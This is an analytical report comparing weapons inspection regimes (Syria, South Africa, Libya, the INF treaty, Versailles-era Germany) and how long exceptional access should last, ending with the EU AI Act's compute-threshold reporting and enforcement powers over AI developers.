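Each visit can lead to months of further work. In August 2025 inspectors took samples from decaying buried barrels. The analysis found a chemical warfare agent and one of its breakdown products, and the OPCW sent Syria a summary on 8 January 2026. Three days later inspectors took four more samples, which contained a second agent. Syria received those results on 11 May, about nine months after the first samples were taken.

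Evidence can disappear even when the government is helping, as happened at a site near Aleppo. Syria had reported 75 undeclared cylinders there to the OPCW, but when inspectors arrived in late January 2026 the cylinders were gone. More than a dozen large containers remained, and the team took eight samples from them. According to Rev's transcript *UN Security Council Meeting on 3/10/26* (2026), Syrian officials then established that someone had removed the cylinders and reportedly had them destroyed at a local scrapyard. The army opened an investigation. Nothing published so far suggests a cover-up, but inspectors may never learn what the cylinders held.

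### The bombs and rockets of May 2026

Inspectors left Syria on 17 March 2026 because of threats linked to the wider regional war. They resumed work that spring, and in early May a team set out for several undeclared sites in the northern coastal and central areas. The OPCW reported that the team found dozens of undeclared munitions, including aerial bombs and rockets, along with chemicals, equipment and thousands of pages of documents.

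Syria's envoy to the OPCW, Mohammad Katoub, told Reuters that Syrian teams working with the inspectors had found more than 70 rockets and bombs, raw ingredients for sarin, and equipment for mixing and storing chemical weapons (quoted in al-bab's *Syria arrests 18 chemical weapons suspects Russia mocks renewed investigation*, 2026). Arab News' *What the discovery of Assad-era chemical weapons means for Syria* reports that the rockets were of the type used at Ghouta in 2013 and that the bombs matched those from attacks in 2017.

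In June Syria amended its declaration to add a production facility, a chemical used to make nerve agents, empty munitions, and two storage facilities for the newly found items. Nakamitsu told the Security Council on 3 September that inspectors had verified the destruction of 42 aerial bombs in August. According to United Nations' *The situation in the Middle East* (2026), an automatic transcript of the meeting, she said this was the first time since 2014 that the OPCW had verified the destruction of Syrian chemical munitions.

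The American representative described the 42 bombs as empty, so they posed less immediate danger than filled ones, but they still prove that Syria's original declaration was incomplete. They were only part of the find, since Katoub had counted more than 70 munitions.

The OPCW's director-general, Sabrina Dallafior, made its latest public statement on 24 November 2026 at the convention's annual conference. *OPCW commends Syria's cooperation in destroying chemical weapons from ousted regime* (Ibrahim, 2026), a report by Syria's state news agency, relays her remarks. She said that in early November a team had identified equipment it believed was connected with making or using chemical weapons, and that she had agreed with Syrian ministers to speed up the work.

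### Why full access has not settled the matter

Of the OPCW's 26 issues, 19 were still open in June 2025. Inspectors learned a great deal over the next year, during which the bombs and rockets turned up, but by May 2026 they had not formally closed any of the 19. OPCW (2026) announced a reassessment of the whole programme in March 2026, with a complete inventory of its sites, equipment and munitions, which suggests the old declaration is a poor starting point.

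Full access can miss things in Syria partly because the people now in charge did not run the chemical weapons programme. They can open a building, but they may not know what it was for. By October 2026 they had given the OPCW more than 100,000 documents, but Syria's foreign minister, Asaad al-Shaibani, listed land mines, damaged sites, and records that Assad's government had hidden or destroyed among the remaining obstacles.

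Outsiders trying to remove the danger have also destroyed evidence. After Assad fell, Israel bombed what its foreign minister called Syria's "residual chemical weapons capabilities", according to the Arms Control Association's *New Chemical Weapons Cache Uncovered in Syria*. An air strike may keep a weapon away from militants, but it can leave inspectors unable to count what was there. Inspectors in Iraq made a similar mistake when they smashed centrifuge parts before studying them. The first of Kelley's six lessons is not to destroy evidence too early.

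The OPCW now faces this choice. In October 2025 its Executive Council allowed faster on-site destruction in exceptional cases. The organisation is still working out with Syria how to do this safely while preserving evidence of past attacks.

Security also limits the pace. Syria told the Security Council in September that repeated Israeli attacks had at times completely stopped inspection and destruction work. Inspectors took about 14 months to visit just over 20 places, and at that rate the remaining hundred or so would take roughly six more years. The pace may improve now that both sides have agreed to speed up, and some of the suspected sites will probably prove irrelevant. Any site that does matter will need more work after the visit.

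The convention's members have still rewarded progress. In 2021 they made the return of Syria's rights depend on completing the three tasks set in 2020. In November 2025 they let the Executive Council take "any progress made" into account instead, and in July 2026 the council restored Syria's rights. Syria now wants a timetable for finishing the inspections and ending the exceptional measures.

### South Africa opens a finished programme

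South Africa is the usual example of how quickly a willing government can satisfy inspectors. By Kelley's count, the country built seven nuclear devices, which it had secretly dismantled by 1991. It joined the NPT only that year, so it had broken no treaty. Its first report to the IAEA listed a large stock of highly enriched uranium. Outsiders guessed correctly that this came from a weapons programme, but South Africa did not have to explain it and kept silent until 1993.

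South Africa then invited the IAEA to visit any place connected with the programme, and to ask for access to other places case by case. Kelley, who carried out the weapons part of the investigation, writes that South Africa granted every request. Inspectors drove rental cars and chose their own hotels. The weapons investigation took only about 30 person-days in the field, while checking the uranium took hundreds more.

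South Africa had set two limits in advance. Inspectors could not ask who had supplied the programme from abroad, because the answers might have led to prosecutions for breaking sanctions. They also could not examine the military systems that might have been used to deliver the weapons. Kelley found the limits reasonable and says they did not stop the IAEA from resolving the case.

Missing records caused more difficulty, because South Africa had destroyed most of them along with the weapons. Inspectors had to reconstruct the programme from people, buildings and the uranium. Many of the surviving political papers were in Afrikaans, which nobody on the IAEA's teams could translate properly. A Norwegian inspector worked out the gist of some because the language resembled his own.

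How long the case took depends on what counts as an answer:

- **Within six months**, inspectors understood how South Africa had dismantled the weapons and had a reasonably complete picture of its nuclear material.
- **By 1995**, the IAEA had finished verifying that South Africa's first report was correct.
- **In 2004**, it stopped its special checks on the old weapons facilities and equipment.
- **In 2010**, it concluded for the first time that all of the country's nuclear material was in peaceful use or otherwise accounted for.

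The gap between 1995 and 2010 reflects the difference between a correct declaration and a complete one, not 15 years of worry about a secret bomb. The 2010 conclusion also required an Additional Protocol, which South Africa did not have until 2002. Some of the remaining work was tedious accounting, such as measuring the uranium in drums of mixed waste, which went on until 2012.

Some doubts can no longer be resolved. Kelley, who carried out the investigation himself, says only that South Africa's statements about its weapons were true "as far as could be determined". Checking his work would be hard, because the IAEA lost its day-to-day files on the visits in the late 1990s and shredded some of them when they turned up in 2008.

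### Libya and the bomb drawings

Libya belonged to the NPT throughout its secret programme, so the work it admitted in December 2003 breached its obligations. Western intelligence agencies already knew much about its purchases from the smuggling network of A. Q. Khan, a Pakistani nuclear scientist. But Kelley reports that they were surprised that Libya also had drawings and instructions for building a nuclear weapon.

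The IAEA must not spread weapon designs, and most of its inspectors come from countries without nuclear weapons. Its members therefore agreed that two inspectors with security clearance, from two nuclear-armed states, would study the drawings. The pair then searched Libya for the equipment and skills needed to build the device. They knew from the drawings what to look for, whereas inspectors in South Africa had to work largely without such records.

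In March 2004 the IAEA's board found Libya in non-compliance. It reported the case to the Security Council "for information purposes only", as it had done with Romania, and praised Libya for correcting the breach. *Exposing Nuclear Non-compliance* (Goldschmidt, 2009) lists the rewards that followed: the United States stopped applying one of its sanctions laws to Libya in April 2004 and removed the country from its list of state sponsors of terrorism in 2006. These rewards gave Libya a reason to keep cooperating that Iraq had lacked in the 1990s.

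In September 2008 the IAEA reported that Libya had given it prompt and unrestricted access to places, information and people, beyond what its agreements required. From then on, the agency would treat inspections there as routine. Libya reached this point less than five years after its admission, but a return to routine inspections was a weaker statement than the one the IAEA made about South Africa in 2010. Access to Libya could not show who else had copies of the drawings.

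Libya's chemical weapons show that a voluntary disclosure can be incomplete. Muammar Gaddafi's government joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2004, declared a stockpile of mustard agent, and won praise for its openness. After he fell in 2011, the new authorities declared more mustard agent and artillery shells that his government had left out.

### Does cooperation matter more than legal power?

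| | Syria under Assad, from 2013 | Syria since December 2024 | South Africa (nuclear) | Libya (nuclear) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Basis for access** | OPCW decision and Resolution 2118 | The same | An invitation that went beyond ordinary inspection rights | Voluntary access beyond its agreements |
| **Who had hidden the programme** | The government under inspection | The previous government | The government that revealed it | The government that revealed it |
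| **Records and people** | Controlled by the officials who had hidden the weapons | Over 100,000 documents; interviews with former weapons experts | Most weapons records destroyed; staff available | Weapon drawings; access to the people the IAEA asked to see |
| **Time to a conclusion** | None in 11 years | None after almost two years | Main picture in six months; full conclusion in 2010 | Routine inspections after less than five years |
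| **What remained uncertain** | 19 of 26 issues | The true size of the programme | Foreign suppliers; details lost with the records | Who else had the drawings |

Syria provides the best evidence that cooperation matters. The same inspection rights led to years of fruitless meetings under Assad, but to the discovery of a hidden stock of munitions within 14 months of the inspectors' return under his successors. Besides goodwill, though, the new government has control of the archives and no reason to protect the officials who hid the weapons. It has also arrested 18 suspects, which might persuade some witnesses to talk and frighten others into silence.

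Assad's own record also complicates the claim, because much of what looks like voluntary cooperation began with a threat. His government handed over about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals in 2014, when it still feared air strikes, and Libya gave up its programme after watching the invasion of Iraq. The threat to Syria got the declared stockpile out of the country, but it didn't make the declaration complete.

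South Africa may be only weak evidence that inspectors can manage without special legal powers, because its leaders had already given up the weapons and wanted the world to believe them. Governments in that position have little left to hide, so a quick result may reflect their reasons for inviting inspectors more than how well invited inspections work. If South Africa had used its two limits to conceal something important, the IAEA would have had no special mandate to override them.

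The best evidence that legal powers help inspectors find hidden programmes comes from Iraq in the 1990s. Inspectors there had binding rights and foreign intelligence, and they exposed much of what an uncooperative government had hidden. Iraq opened its sites promptly in 2002–03, but by then it was too late for its cooperation to be believed.

Comparing Syria and South Africa can't isolate the effect of cooperation, because too much else differs between them. Syria had a change of government, over 100 suspected sites and continuing violence. South Africa was stable enough for inspectors to get around by rental car, and its programme was much smaller. Inspectors can also detect missing nuclear material by checking whether the inventory balances, but they have no such check for empty bombs. Any of these differences could help explain why the main questions about South Africa took months to answer,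 while those about Syria remain open after 13 years.

It is more convincing to say only that cooperation helps most when the people offering it know what was hidden, as the South Africans did and Syria's new leaders largely do not. No treaty can guarantee cooperation, but a treaty can establish a right of entry in advance for inspectors to use later. The 2013 rules achieved little against Assad after the declared stockpile was gone, but they were still in force when he fell. Inspectors could therefore return within three months without negotiating a new mandate, and the new government inherited a duty to declare and destroy whatever was found.

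## How long should exceptional access last?

The 2013 rules on Syria's chemical weapons had no end date, so the new government is still subject to measures designed for the old one. Exceptional access can end on a set date, end when somebody judges that a condition has been met, or continue permanently.

### Thirteen years at a missile factory

With a fixed end date, the inspected state knows exactly what it is agreeing to. Its government can defend inspections more easily at home if it can name the day they will end. No rival can prolong them by raising the standard for compliance or vetoing a finding that the state has met it, as Iraq feared the United States would.

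Under the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to destroy their land-based missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres and to inspect each other for a fixed term of 13 years. *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?* (Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari, 2026) reports that thirty American inspectors lived beside a missile factory at Votkinsk in Russia and watched every lorry that left, to make sure none carried a banned SS-20 missile. Soviet inspectors kept the same watch on a factory in Utah. Each side could also make up to 20 short-notice visits a year to other listed sites at first, then 15, and 10 a year for the last five years. The inspections ended on schedule in 2001, although the Soviet Union had ceased to exist ten years earlier.

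A fixed end date for exceptional access doesn't depend on what inspectors have found, so a state that stalls until the date passes may keep whatever it has hidden. The 2015 deal with Iran collapsed too early to test its 15- to 25-year terms.

Stalling was less of a danger under the INF treaty. Both sides had declared their missiles, which were large and hard to hide. Each side also had inspectors on the other's territory, so a government that obstructed inspections risked losing its own access. A state caught with a hidden programme doesn't face that risk, because it has no reciprocal access to lose.

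Inspections under the INF treaty ended in 2001, but the ban on the missiles continued. In 2014 the United States accused Russia of testing a banned cruise missile. Russia denied it, neither side had a right to inspect, and the United States left the treaty in 2019. Keeping inspectors at Votkinsk would probably not have helped, since the factory made ballistic missiles. A fixed end date for exceptional access is safe only if the checks that continue afterwards could detect a new programme before it is finished. IAEA inspections can provide some of that protection in a state that has an Additional Protocol, but the INF treaty had nothing comparable after 2001.

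### Allied inspectors in Germany

If exceptional access ends only when the state has done what it promised, the state gains nothing by stalling, because delay keeps the inspectors there longer. But somebody has to decide when the state has complied, and the people who decide may disagree or have other aims. Germany's disarmament after the First World War suffered from both problems.

The Treaty of Versailles, which came into force in January 1920, limited the German army to 100,000 men and banned conscription, tanks, submarines, poison gas and an air force. Three Allied commissions, for the army, the navy and the air, supervised the military clauses that had deadlines. Their members could go "to any point whatever in German territory" as often as they liked, according to the treaty text in the US State Department's *Section IV.—Inter-Allied Commissions of Control (Art. 203 to 210)*. Germany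 had to give them any documents they needed, supply labour to destroy its own weapons, and pay their costs, which reached nearly 29 million gold marks. The treaty set no date for the commissions to leave, and their work would end when Germany had carried out the clauses they supervised.

The commissions could inspect but had little power to enforce. *Disarmament in Perspective* (Burns and Urquidi, 1968), a study for the US arms control agency, explains that inspectors who met obstruction had to ask the Allied governments to apply pressure. German liaison officers were supposed to accompany the inspectors but sometimes failed to appear, which gave the officer in charge of a site an excuse to refuse entry. Even willing officials could argue about what counted as a weapon. One British general asked whether a field kitchen was war material. Another reported that the machines for making sporting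 and military rifles were practically the same.

### When was Germany disarmed?

Much of the work was finished within two years. By August 1921 Germany had cut its army to 100,000 men and destroyed the weapons the Allies had designated. But some factories had not converted to civilian production, the police still looked too much like soldiers, and armed private associations survived.

The Allies had disagreed since 1920 about what such failures meant. At a conference that April, David Lloyd George, the British prime minister, said he did not doubt the German government's good faith. His French counterpart, Alexandre Millerand, said the Germans had lied and cheated before and after the war. Germany needed more time if Lloyd George was right, but punishment if Millerand was. The inspectors couldn't settle the question, because the heads of the military commission's three branches disagreed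 too. One thought the German government was eager to disarm, another that it had made an effort, and the third that officials were deliberately causing delay.

In 1922 the Allies replaced the air commission with a smaller Committee of Guarantee. They offered to do the same with the army and navy commissions if Germany settled five remaining points. Germany answered that any further supervision belonged to the League of Nations.

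Then inspection almost stopped for reasons unrelated to disarmament. In January 1923 France and Belgium occupied the Ruhr, Germany's industrial heartland, because Germany had fallen behind on its war reparations. Germany refused to cooperate with French or Belgian inspectors, and Britain would not inspect without them. Inspectors made only three visits that year.

In 1924 the Allies demanded a general inspection, and Germany agreed, expecting it to be the last. It began on 8 September, and inspectors made almost 800 visits in six weeks, or about 19 a day, roughly twice the rate of the UN inspections in Iraq in 2002–03. The Allied inspectors found that Germany had not put right most of the five points from 1922, and discovered many new breaches. One was that the army had revived, under another name, its General Staff, the planning body that the treaty had abolished.

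The Allies used these findings to justify keeping troops around Cologne beyond the planned departure date of January 1925. Germany fairly complained that the Allies had listed only general categories of failure, which gave it nothing specific to correct. The Allies did not supply a detailed list until June, partly because they could not agree on what to do about the evidence. The list had 13 headings and several dozen charges.

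By November 1925, Germany had made progress on most of the list and only three disputes remained. The Allies decided to leave the Cologne area without waiting to resolve them, but still would not name a date for the inspectors' departure. Britain's foreign secretary, Austen Chamberlain, told Parliament in February 1926 that the commission would leave once it had brought its task to "a satisfactory conclusion" (Hansard, 1926). The Press Association's *Germany Must Disarm* reported that French officials were meanwhile claiming Germany had done nothing to reform its military organisations and police, which Berlin denied.

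### The disclosures of December 1926

During these disputes, the German army was working with the Soviet Union. In March 1922 it had signed a preliminary contract with the aircraft maker Junkers to build planes there. The two armies also discussed an air base, flight training, shells, poison gas and, later, tanks. Speidel (1953) describes a disguised company with offices in Berlin and Moscow, set up partly to obtain artillery ammunition that Germany could not make at home or get from the Allies.

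The public learned about this work while the Allies were agreeing to leave:

- **3 December 1926:** The Manchester Guardian published an article by its Berlin correspondent, Frederick Voigt, under the headline "Cargoes of Munitions from Russia to Germany". It described the Junkers agreement, according to a history by Frank McDonough that Far Outliers' *Russo-German Rearmament, 1926* (2024) quotes.
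- **12 December:** Germany and the Allies signed a protocol that set 31 January 1927 as the date for the military commission to leave.
- **16 December:** Philipp Scheidemann, a leading Social Democrat, told the German parliament about the cooperation with the Soviet army. He also said that the army was evading the 100,000-man limit (Weimarer Republik's *December 1926*). Opponents shouted "knave" and "traitor", and the Nationalists walked out, according to the Press Association's *German Politics*.
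- **17 December:** Parliament passed a vote of no confidence and the government resigned. Chancellor Wilhelm Marx had declined to answer Scheidemann's speech, saying that its details concerned past events (Hawera Star's *Secret Arming* (1926)).

The Allies kept to their plan, and the commission closed on 31 January, although they and Germany were still settling a dispute over fortifications on Germany's eastern border. The commission had ordered the destruction of 50,000 guns, 100,000 machine guns and over 14,000 aeroplanes, according to a news cable in Papers Past's *German Disarmament*. Time magazine reported that the Allies had accepted a "practical minimum" of German armament instead of insisting on the treaty's exact terms.

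Within a day of the commission's closing, the two sides compromised on the fortifications. The Allies had wanted Germany to demolish 88 structures, Germany had offered 20, and they settled on 28. Germany would not allow a new inspection team, but it admitted individual Allied experts. By July 1927 the experts had reported that the demolition was completely satisfactory, as Chamberlain's ministry told Parliament (Hansard, 1927).

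A political judgement, rather than the original condition, decided when the inspectors left. Britain was impatient to end the inspections, relations with Germany had improved, and the Allies eventually accepted that the remaining breaches were not serious enough to justify staying. That judgement may have been reasonable, but the inspectors had not concluded that Germany had met all its obligations.

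The inspectors might not have discovered the Soviet work even if they had stayed longer, because their rights stopped at the German border. Burns and Urquidi think that making banned weapons abroad through private firms may even have been legal. They conclude that the commissions missed no significant evasion, which is hard to reconcile with their statement that the Allies did not know about the early cooperation with Moscow. Their conclusion depends on treating that cooperation as minor. The few planes built in Russia were, but a place to train pilots was valuable to an army that the treaty had barred from having an air force.

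### A right that the League never used

The Versailles treaty also gave inspectors a permanent right to return. As long as the treaty remained in force, Germany had to assist any investigation that the League's Council considered necessary. The Council could decide by majority vote, so Germany could not block an investigation alone, even after it gained a Council seat in 1926.

The League prepared to use this power. According to the US State Department's *Section V.—General articles (Art. 211 to 213)*, any League member could send the Council evidence. An investigation would need at least three experts of different nationalities, and in 1925 the Council gave such teams extensive rights to enter and search. It then asked Germany and three other defeated countries to confirm that they would cooperate, but none did.

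The Council never investigated Germany. Its only case under these rules concerned Hungary. On 1 January 1928, Austrian customs officers seized five railway wagons of machine-gun parts at the Hungarian border. The parts had come from Italy with papers describing them as machine parts. The Council could not establish where the parts were going, and ended the case with a resolution expressing regret.

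The Allies had plenty of evidence about Germany. A French-led military committee kept sending complaints to the Conference of Ambassadors, a standing body of Allied diplomats. Some were trivial, such as one about German officers attending a ski championship in the demilitarised zone, while others concerned secret military associations and a German firm that advertised military aircraft. Britain replied that only the League could now act. In January 1930 the head of the British army listed eight kinds of violation. His staff had found the banned General Staff listed in the German defence ministry's telephone directory.

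The case for permanent access is that people who worked on a dismantled programme still know how to rebuild it, so the risk never disappears. A cheating state also can't wait for permanent access to expire. But governments tire of maintaining exceptional measures, and a state has less reason to cooperate if cooperation can never end the inspections. Germany's permanent obligations ended in practice when it openly ignored them. It reintroduced conscription in 1935, and the League of Nations Council condemned this but did nothing more. Iraq's open-ended monitoring continued after the government it was meant for had fallen.

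Permanent inspection can last if it is light and applies to many states. Ordinary IAEA inspections continue for as long as a state belongs to the NPT, and most governments accept this because other members without nuclear weapons have the same duty. Germany, by contrast, had to accept inspections that the victors did not.

A fourth or fifth general inspection might not have prevented German rearmament. Burns and Urquidi doubt that the evasions of 1920–32 added much to Germany's strength, and found no sign that they increased after the commission left. They also judge that military attachés and other intelligence sources were about as good at spotting violations as the inspectors. They call these findings tentative because research on the German documents was incomplete in 1968. If they are right, the Allies mainly lacked the will to act on what they knew, and no rule about when inspections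 end can fix that.

### Goldschmidt's temporary protocol

The IAEA's difficulties in Iran led its former head of inspections to draft a better condition. Goldschmidt (2008), in *IAEA Safeguards*, proposed a Temporary Complementary Protocol that would apply only to a state that the IAEA's board had found in non-compliance. The UN Security Council would first adopt a standing resolution, before any particular case arose. A new case would then go through these steps:

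1. The IAEA's board reports the state's non-compliance to the Council.
2. At the agency's request, the Council adopts a Chapter VII resolution that imposes the protocol on the state.
3. Within 60 days, and then every three months, the agency's director general reports whether the state is cooperating fully.
4. If it isn't, the Council orders it to suspend enriching uranium, extracting plutonium and related work. The director general reports again within 60 days.
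5. If the state still refuses, the Council orders all countries to stop supplying it with military equipment.

The protocol would give inspectors access to places, people and documents within 24 hours of a request. It would keep the Additional Protocol's shorter notice period for sites they were already visiting. Inspectors could record interviews, bring their own interpreters, drive their own cars and take original documents away for forensic tests. The state could ask for managed access, but could not use it to delay or prevent necessary inspection work.

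Each power addressed a problem that inspectors had faced in Iran. For example, the agency had asked for a "visit" to Parchin instead of using the Additional Protocol because a visit let inspectors look around immediately. Interviews often took place months or years after the agency requested them, in a government office with officials present. In January 2005 Iran showed the agency a handwritten page about a 1987 offer of centrifuge technology, but did not provide a copy until October 2007.

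A state could have three days' warning of a visit despite the 24-hour limit. If the agency has a question about the state's declaration, it must normally give the state 48 hours to clear it up before requesting access. The agency can skip this stage if it thinks the delay would defeat the purpose of the visit.

In Goldschmidt's explanation, the protocol would end when the board passed a resolution confirming that the issues behind it, and any that arose while it was in force, had been resolved. His draft text also requires the board to conclude that the state has no undeclared nuclear material or activities and that its declarations are correct and complete. Inspectors can finish a list of issues, but the added requirement means establishing that nothing else exists, which took until 2010 in South Africa.

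### Would the Security Council cooperate?

Goldschmidt wanted the Council to adopt each resolution automatically, because states such as Iran and North Korea had counted on a permanent member to protect them. But a promise to vote a certain way doesn't remove the veto, so any permanent member could still block the standing resolution, the resolution imposing the protocol on a particular state, or either of the penalties.

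The Council could avoid some of these votes by making the protocol binding as soon as the board reported a state, unless the Council voted to stop it. The 2015 deal with Iran used this method to restore UN sanctions. Russia and China now refuse to recognise the restored sanctions, so a rule that avoids the veto still needs the major powers to support it later.

The trigger is also less automatic than it appears. As Goldschmidt described in 2009, IAEA inspectors told the board in 2004 and 2005 that South Korea and Egypt had failed to report nuclear work. South Korea's unreported work included experiments in enriching uranium and extracting plutonium. The board made no formal finding against either country, and Goldschmidt thought its decision on South Korea was partly political.

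Goldschmidt thought his protocol would probably have led the board to report Iran to the Security Council in November 2003 instead of February 2006. Iran could not then have bargained with promises of cooperation, because the Council would have required it to cooperate anyway. But the protocol could also have delayed or prevented the report, because a country's friends on the board have a stronger reason to block a report that sets off a series of penalties. Goldschmidt answered a similar worry by pointing to Libya, which the board reported without asking for any punishment. That answer works for a state that has already confessed, but not for one that denies everything.

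The way the protocol would end is the best part of the design. The IAEA's board would end it by resolution, so no permanent member of the Security Council could keep it in force alone, whereas the United States could do so with the export ban on Iraq.

### How much does a clean year prove?

Inspectors can't be certain that nothing is still hidden, so a condition for ending exceptional access needs to set out roughly how much doubt is acceptable. A simple calculation shows how quickly doubt should fall when inspectors find nothing.

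Suppose 100 countries have each been caught with a hidden programme. Fifty of them are still hiding something, and inspectors have a 30 per cent chance each year of finding it in each country. In the first year they find it in 15 countries. Of the 85 countries where they found nothing, 35 are still hiding something, so the chance that any one of the 85 is hiding something is 41 per cent.

The general formula, which follows from Bayes' rule for updating probabilities, is:

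doubt after *n* clean years = *p*(1 − *d*)ⁿ ÷ [*p*(1 − *d*)ⁿ + (1 − *p*)]

Here *p* is the chance at the start that something is hidden, and *d* is the yearly chance of finding it. If *p* is 50 per cent, *d* is 30 per cent and inspectors find nothing, the chance that something is still hidden falls to about 14 per cent after five years and 3 per cent after ten. If *d* is only 10 per cent, that chance is still 26 per cent after ten years.

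A state can also restart secret work, so doubt never reaches zero, because new risk keeps replacing the risk that inspections remove. If *r* is the yearly chance that a state with nothing hidden restarts, the odds that it is hiding something settle at *r*(1 − *d*) ÷ (*d* − *r*). Suppose *r* is 2 per cent. In the 30 per cent case, the odds are then 0.014 ÷ 0.28, or 1 to 20, so the probability of hidden work never falls below a level just under 5 per cent.

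| Clean years | 30% chance of a find | 10% chance of a find | 30%, with 2% restart risk | 10%, with 2% restart risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **0** | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| **1** | 41% | 47% | 42% | 48% |
| **5** | 14% | 37% | 18% | 42% |
| **10** | 3% | 26% | 8% | 36% |
| **20** | Under 0.1% | 11% | 5% | 27% |

These numbers are illustrative, and nobody has measured the real ones, but they show why one fixed term can't suit every case. If we ignore the risk of a restart, inspectors with a 30 per cent chance each year of finding a hidden programme need nine clean years to bring doubt below 5 per cent, while inspectors with a 10 per cent chance need 28.

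The board's initial level of suspicion matters too. If it begins 90 per cent sure that a state is hiding something, and inspections have the same 30 per cent chance of finding it each year, the board will still be 60 per cent sure after five years of finding nothing and 20 per cent sure after ten.

The least realistic assumption is that inspectors have the same chance of finding a hidden store every year. A store they have missed for five years may be one that their methods can't detect. Suppose this is true of half of all hidden programmes, and that the chance that something is hidden starts at 50 per cent. After ten years of finding nothing, that chance would still be 34 per cent, and it would never fall below a third. More years of the same inspections would hardly help, so inspectors would need a new source of information, such as the archives that Syria's new government opened.

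The formula also assumes that inspectors can work freely and recognise what they find. A year in which the state keeps them out should not count as clean. Inspectors made only three visits in Germany in 1923, so that year would not have counted towards ending its inspections.

### Reducing access in steps

A stepped rule combines parts of all three approaches by giving the state dates to work towards, making each reduction depend on its conduct, and giving inspectors a permanent right to return. The first stage might allow full snap access until the state had answered a published list of questions and inspectors had worked for five years without obstruction. The second might allow fewer visits a year. After that, the state would return to ordinary inspections, but inspectors could still demand wider access if new evidence appeared.

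The calculation supports keeping some inspections in the second stage. Suppose doubt has fallen to the 5 per cent floor and the restart risk stays at 2 per cent a year. If inspectors leave, doubt rises to about 14 per cent in five years. If they stay but are half as likely as before to find something, doubt levels off at about 12 per cent. The benefit over five years is small, but without inspections doubt keeps rising.

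It also matters whether a reduction cuts the number of inspections or the inspectors' rights. The Committee of Guarantee for aviation in Germany had a smaller staff than the commission it replaced, and it also needed German permission for most of its inspections. The INF treaty reduced the number of short-notice visits but left the inspectors' rights intact. The INF approach is better because a state can't predict which place a team will choose, even if the team comes only ten times a year.

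A state might object that a permanent right to return means it is never free of suspicion. This is a real drawback, and it would be unacceptable if any hostile government could restart full inspections at will. Use of the right must therefore be limited. The inspection body, not a rival state, could ask to visit a named place and give its reasons. The visit would go ahead unless a majority of the board voted to stop it, but restoring full snap access for years would require the board to vote in favour.

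### Who has to prove what?

At first, the burden of proof should fall mainly on the state that hid the programme. It knows who worked there, what they bought and where the equipment went, while inspectors have to find these things out. It has also given a false account before, so its word alone is not enough.

A state should only have to prove what it can prove. It can produce records, make staff available and account for each machine that a supplier says it delivered. It can't prove that there is no secret building anywhere in the country. Even accounting for specific items can become impossible if the evidence is gone, as it was for the weapons Iraq destroyed in secret. That was Iraq's fault, but punishing it forever would not have brought the records back. In such cases the board should record what nobody can resolve and decide whether the missing items could still be dangerous.

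Once the state has answered the listed questions, full access should end unless those who want it to continue can name an unresolved issue and win a new vote, perhaps every year. In 1925 such a rule would have given Germany a clear task and made its complaint about vague charges a weaker excuse.

Inspectors should be able to return later without proof that the state has cheated, because they need to return to find out whether it has. One credible, specific lead should be enough for a single visit. The board could also require a few visits every year, whether or not anyone suspects the state. Regular visits would keep each request from looking like an accusation, which was a problem with both the League's right to investigate and challenge inspections.

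## What can authorities compel under today's AI reporting rules?

AI reporting rules mostly let an authority demand information from a developer it already knows about. The European Union can also demand access to a model and, for certain AI products, enter a company's premises. But its right of entry was not written for undeclared training runs, which are large enough to report but which the developer did not disclose.

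### What developers must report in the EU

The EU AI Act is the EU's main law on AI. Some of its strictest duties apply to developers of general-purpose models, which can perform a wide range of tasks, when training a model takes more than 10²⁵ FLOP (individual arithmetic operations). The law treats these models as posing "systemic risk" unless the developer can show otherwise. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) puts the training compute of OpenAI's GPT-4 at about twice the threshold.

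The Act applies to any company that puts a general-purpose model on the European market, wherever it is located, according to law firm Osborne Clarke's *AI Act EN Omnibus Redline*. The European Commission's *Article 52* requires the developer to notify the Commission, the EU's executive, within two weeks of crossing the threshold or learning that it will. The news site PPC Land reports that the Commission's guidelines extend this duty to the planning stage. A company has to reserve computing power for a large training run in advance, so it can forecast how much it will use.

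Early notice is useful because training can be quick. A data centre with 10,000 H100-equivalents, each with the computing power of one Nvidia H100 chip, reaches 10²⁵ FLOP in about 29 days if each sustains 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second. With 100,000, it takes about three days, so a developer that counted the two-week notice period only from the day it reached the threshold could finish the run before its notice was due.

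The developer must also give its estimate of the total and explain its method, PPC Land reports. A common rule of thumb is:

training compute ≈ 6 × *N* × *D*

Here *N* is the number of parameters, the model's adjustable values, and *D* is the number of tokens, the fragments of text it learns from. A model with 300 billion parameters and 10 trillion tokens needs about 1.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP. If its developer reported only 5 trillion tokens, the estimate would drop to 9 × 10²⁴, just under the threshold. The Commission could count the parameters in the finished model, but it would need training records to check the token count.

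If the Commission learns of an unreported model that presents systemic risks, it can designate the model on its own initiative. This stops a developer from escaping its duties by not reporting the model, but only if the Commission finds out that the model exists.

### From a suspicion to a fine

The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026, through a department called the AI Office. Suppose a former employee reveals that a company is selling a model in Europe that it should have reported and didn't. The case could go like this:

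1. **Alert.** The European Commission has recruited 60 independent experts to a scientific panel. Under the European Commission's *Article 90*, the panel can send the AI Office a formal alert if it suspects that a model meets the conditions for systemic risk. An alert needs a simple majority of the members, according to Springlex's *Article 18 Procedure to issue qualified alerts*, which means 31 votes if all 60 seats are filled. The Commission can also act without one.
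2. **Request for information.** The European Commission's *Article 91* lets it demand the developer's technical documents and anything else it needs to judge compliance. It has to state its purpose and set a deadline.
3. **Evaluation.** If the answers are not enough, the AI Office can test the model or have outside experts do so. The European Commission's *Article 92* requires it to consult a board first, and lets the Commission ask for source code.
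4. **Orders.** The Commission can tell the developer to comply, restrict the model's availability or withdraw it from the market, under the European Commission's *Article 93*.
5. **Fine.** The European Commission's *Article 101* sets the maximum at 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

The same maximum fine applies to a developer that withholds documents or refuses access to a model. The law sets no lower cap for such refusals, although Christoph (2026) gives one of 1 per cent in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*. He calculates that 3 per cent of turnover would exceed €9 billion for Google's parent company, Alphabet. For companies with a turnover below €500 million, the maximum is €15 million.

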